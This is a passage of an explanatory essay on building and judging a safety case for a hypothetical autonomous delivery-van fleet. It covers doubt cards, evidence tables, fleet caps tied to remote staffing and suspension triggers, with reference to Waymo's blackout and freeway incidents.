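Tests of listed disruptions cannot support the words "or not". The argument relies instead on the fact that vans can block a street only by being in it, whatever put them there. The company can count stopped vans without knowing why they stopped, and can give each van a way out of the lane that doesn't depend on the cause. The top claim then rests on four smaller ones:

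1. The planner copes with most disruptions, so the company rarely has to withdraw the fleet.
2. An alarm sounds within three minutes if an unusual number of vans stop or ask for help.
3. A van gives way to a siren immediately, and leaves the traffic lane if it has waited a minute for an answer.
4. Couriers can collect urgent medicines from parked vans and deliver them in time.

Writing the case can expose faults that the tests missed. A fallback suggested earlier let a van wait three minutes for a reply before parking, but the ambulance limit is two minutes, so a van could follow its rule and still break the limit. The fourth claim also has a gap, because couriers can't cross the river when all four crossings are shut. Either pharmacies would have to keep a stock on the south bank, or the company would have to stop carrying urgent medicines across the river.

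### Recording the doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) builds on work by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby to sort the remaining doubts into three kinds. Deductive doubt concerns the logic. For example, a count of stopped vans would miss a line of slow-moving vans that could delay an ambulance. Evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence, as when the company tests a planner in the same simulator it used for training. Contextual doubt concerns the world outside the system. The city might remove half its kerb parking next spring, and the company could discover the effect only by monitoring the service.

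Companies often record such doubts badly, so a later reviewer can't tell who raised one or why somebody dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card that answers six questions. One of the van company's cards might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | Vans may not find a legal place to stop |
| Why does it matter? | They would stay in traffic lanes and break the limit on stopped vans |
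| Where does it apply? | The city centre on busy evenings |
| Who raised it? | A city parking officer, during a drill |
| When should someone look again? | Before each expansion and after any change to parking |
| How does the company deal with it? | It limits the fleet's size. The remaining risk is an evening busier than any in the trials |

The cards have been tried on two case studies but not yet in user studies, so nobody knows whether they help reviewers catch more mistakes. They require very few resources, though, and the last two rows would be useful in any format.

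### What each piece of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What would defeat it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed disruption families | The planner copes with changes it was not built for | Developers saw the problems, or had trained on similar ones | The outsider who chose the families |
| Failure searches, with a stated budget of 20,000 runs | Serious failures are hard to find with that much effort | The search could not select the disturbance that matters, or the simulator is wrong | A second team with its own search program |
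| Whole-system drills | Alarms, staff and emergency services work together | Staff knew the date, or too few vans took part | The fire and ambulance services |
| Measured fallback capacity | Staff and kerb space can handle the whole fleet at once | The company measured it with rested staff on quiet streets | An auditor who watches a full shift |
| Timed withdrawal | The vans leave the traffic lanes soon enough | The clock stopped when the order went out | City traffic managers, using their own cameras |
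| Independent review | The company has not overlooked an obvious doubt | The reviewer checked only whether staff follow procedures | The regulator, who should choose the reviewer |

The search budget belongs in the table because a finding of no failures means little without it. A company could report the same finding after stopping at 50 runs.

Independent review can also create unwarranted confidence. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and safety case programmes. The auditors spent several days on site and confirmed that remote assistance followed an industry best-practice guide. A month later, the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo (2024) had also reported that TÜV SÜD had assessed its first responder programme, a year before a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

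These audits may have been accurate. A remote team can follow every recommended practice and still have only a quarter of the staff that a blackout requires. Waymo's 2025 announcement describes reviews of policies, training and daily practice, but no measurement of how many requests the agents could answer at once. The van company should therefore ask its reviewer to measure capacity, such as how many vans the staff can clear from the road in 15 minutes.

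### Deciding on a fleet of 300

Suppose the company asks the city's licensing authority to approve all 300 vans. The planner has passed its tests on the sealed families without breaking a loss limit. The failure searches used their full budget, and every remaining failure involves vans waiting for remote staff. The authority therefore concentrates on the drills, which produced three findings:

- Two of the 12 remote staff have to stay on the emergency telephone line, which leaves ten to help the vans.
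- Under pressure, each answer takes three minutes.
- When the company ordered vans off the road during simulated blackouts on busy evenings, 40 out of 100 could not find a legal space without help.

If a disruption forces all 300 vans to stop at once, about 120 of them will need help. Ten staff can clear 50 vans in 15 minutes, leaving 70 in traffic lanes, where the limit is ten. Better routes would not change this result, so the planner's good test scores are irrelevant here.

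In the trials, 40 out of 100 vans needed help. If the trials were independent, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 49 per cent. The table uses 49 per cent rather than 40.

| Vans | Staff able to help | Vans needing help | Still in a lane after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 147 | 97 |
| 120 | 10 | 59 | 9 |
| 120 | None | 59 | 59 |
| 20 | None | 10 | 10 |
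| 300 | 28 | 147 | 7 |

The authority refuses to allow 300 vans and limits the company to 120, which is ten for each remote worker on duty. To run all 300, the company would need 30 staff, two on the telephone and 28 helping vans. Only about five of them would be busy on an ordinary day, so the company will be tempted to argue that the others are unnecessary.

The ceiling does not remove the doubt in the third row. The vans can drive to a car park stored in their memory if only the mobile network fails, and staff can help if only the traffic lights fail. But a large earthquake could disable both at once, which would leave 59 vans stuck. The top claim covers every disruption, so at this point the evidence supports only 20 vans.

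The authority therefore lets the company start with 20 vans. It can grow to 60 once a trial with the lights and network both off shows that enough vans can leave the road unaided. If staff can be reached, 60 vans stay within the limit even if all of them need help, because ten staff can clear 50 in time. Growth to 120 depends on the kerb-space figure, which needs more evidence. The 100 attempts took place on only five evenings, and vans searching on the same evening compete for the same spaces, so the results are less informative than 100 independent ones.

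### Conditions on the approval

A cap on vans that is tied to staffing has to change with the number of staff at work. If three of the 12 are ill, the company takes 30 vans off the road that day. The approval should also exclude streets where the vans had nowhere to stop during the trials, and specify what weather will halt service. An outside warning is a good trigger because managers under commercial pressure can't reinterpret it. Waymo paused its San Francisco service five days after the blackout because the National Weather Service had warned of a storm that might bring flash floods and power cuts, according to a CNBC report summarised by Slashdot.

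Each expansion needs a new test at the larger size. When California enlarged the area where Waymo may operate, the company had to submit an updated passenger safety plan for approval (Waymo, 2026). The van company's authority could require the same when the number of vans grows, and ask for a drill too.

Confidence bootstrapping, the staged approach mentioned earlier, can help set the pace of growth. Salako and Muhammad explain that it gives a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a fixed future period, and the company could use that bound to decide how long each stage lasts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this kind of calculation to new software and new surroundings, but the extension requires partial knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. That relationship is hard to justify for a shared remote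 team, because a small fleet may never fill the team's queue.

The approval also needs triggers for suspension. Dai and colleagues argue that software should gain more autonomy only when each part of the assurance has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. For the van fleet, these might be:

| Signal | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
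| More than ten vans meet dark traffic lights in ten minutes | Start no new trips in that district | Duty manager, with the software acting automatically |
| The average wait for remote help exceeds one minute | Park half of the moving vans | Duty manager, with the software acting automatically |
| Five vans have stood in traffic lanes for five minutes | Withdraw the fleet | Duty manager, or the software if nobody decides within two minutes |
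| An ambulance loses more than one minute | Suspend the service in that district | The city's emergency manager |
| A fault returns after the company has fixed it | Stop operating in the conditions where it occurs | The licensing authority |

Waymo's freeway service shows why the last row is necessary. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes a voluntary pause in May, a recall in June and a return to freeways in July, followed by new incursions into construction zones in November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that after California's ban, Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets but continued rides on ordinary streets. A narrow suspension like this removes the dangerous exposure and keeps the rest of the service.

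The authority should state in advance what evidence would end a suspension. If the repair that failed had already passed the company's own tests, passing them again would prove little. Someone outside the company could instead prepare a new set of road closures, with unfamiliar cones, signs and layouts, and keep it secret until the test.

The last condition is that the company reports near misses. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, want companies to monitor and correct these before losses occur. For the vans, a near miss could be an ambulance delayed by 30 seconds, or six vans stopped in lanes for ten minutes. The company should report every case and its total blocked minutes. Smith wants Waymo to explain what happened in each incident and why, including what it does not yet know. He also wants it to state when and how it has carried out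 its remedies, and wants those remedies to cover "otherwise analogous incidents". After a blackout, these would include any other event that makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

### How much proof to demand

Koopman told Reuters after the blackout that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require "some sort of proof" that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly, Cyprus Mail reported. He is unlikely to mean certainty, since he and Wagner accept in their 2020 paper that conclusive proof before deployment is probably unattainable. They ask for as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from service and a strong safety culture. They also warn companies against lowering their initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

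A company can simulate the effects of an earthquake by cutting the power and network together, closing roads at random and removing half the staff. For the van fleet, the number of vans left in traffic lanes during that test would largely settle whether Koopman's demand has been met. A road operator could ask Waymo for the same test. Until someone publishes such a result, his demand seems reasonable, because the blackout was a milder version of the same event and the fleet did badly.

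Cummings wants federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. A backup centre would help if the main one lost power or caught fire. It would help less with a surge in requests, because in the earlier queue calculation more than half of 300 vans were still waiting even with twice the staff. Regulators could find out how much capacity companies need by collecting data from past emergencies on the peak rate of requests per car, the number of staff on duty and how long they took to answer.

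Both experts also want robotaxi companies to obtain further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This would close a gap, but size alone is a crude threshold. By the van company's figures, 300 vans with 30 remote staff are safer than 150 with 12. A permit based on the number of vehicles per remote worker, measured under emergency load, would distinguish between these fleets.

Riggs takes almost the opposite view. He told CBS News that regulators had required a 5G connection when the cars could have pulled over without one, and that less human interference would make them safer. He has a good point about the confirmation step, which created the queue. But requiring a connection doesn't make a car ask for permission at a dark junction, and Waymo says it introduced that precaution itself. Riggs has also acknowledged the software's limits, saying after the November freeway incidents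 that an automated vehicle often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

The log of proposals and answers suggested earlier would resolve much of this dispute. Suppose it shows that staff correct one proposal in 1,000. In an earthquake, the 59 stranded vans might each have to cross eight dark junctions to reach a car park. If they crossed without asking, their 472 crossings would lead to about one uncorrected mistake in every two such earthquakes. That looks much better than leaving 59 vans in the way of ambulances, provided the roads are passable and the mistakes are no worse than those in the log. Letting vans cross without asking would be harder to defend on an ordinary day, when help arrives in seconds.

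Operators cite the injuries they prevent as evidence for deployment. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar reduction of 81 per cent. The institute's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the institute also found federal monitoring inadequate for tracking a large expansion.

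The benefit looks real, but Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so its crash figures are weak evidence about freeway service. Matching ambulance records to the positions of stopped cars would show how much harm from blocked streets those figures omit.

Operators also argue that they learn from each event. Waymo's change to its dark-signal rule supports this, but the freeway problem returned after a recall. An authority could judge the claim by counting how often faults recur after a company reports them fixed. If they rarely do, the authority could reasonably allow faster expansion.

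### Does delay cost lives?

In their influential 2017 report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued against waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. In one of their scenarios, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than an average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, the cars must be almost perfect from the start, so they arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined.

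The result depends on their assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. RAND explains that the model does not predict either. Koopman and Wagner add that the model assumes a company knows exactly how safe its cars are when it deploys them, which is what is in dispute. Kalra herself said that researchers still needed a way to tell when cars had reached a given level of safety. RAND also disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company, which it said had not influenced the work.

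Kalra and Groves also recognised that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than a delay would. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed. A fleet that blocked ambulances during an earthquake could provoke a stronger reaction, so limits on expansion may protect the long-term benefits that Kalra and Groves counted.

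The van company's decision concerns a much shorter delay. If the authority holds back 180 vans for six months, and each would have driven 60 miles a day, human drivers will cover those two million miles instead. If the vans would have been as safe as Waymo's cars, and the human drivers crash at the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, the delay can be expected to cause about six extra injury crashes, including 0.4 serious ones.

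Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the larger fleet would jam the city and how much harm each jam would do. If a jam happens once a decade, there is about a 5 per cent chance of one in those six months, and it would have to cause about eight serious injuries or deaths to outweigh the crashes. But San Francisco had robotaxi jams in the December blackout and after the July fireworks, less than seven months apart. At two a year, the delay would be worthwhile if two jams in five caused a serious injury or death. Records of ambulance delays and patients' outcomes could show which estimate is closer.

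An authority that imposes a cap should take this drawback into account, but the comparison assumes that the company keeps only 12 remote staff. Each additional van reduces crashes further, while the risk of a jam rises sharply once the fleet exceeds what the staff can handle. If the company hires 18 more people per shift, it can run all 300 vans within its limit on stopped vehicles whenever staff can reach the vans. The authority can shorten the delay by telling the company from the start how many staff it will need for each expansion.
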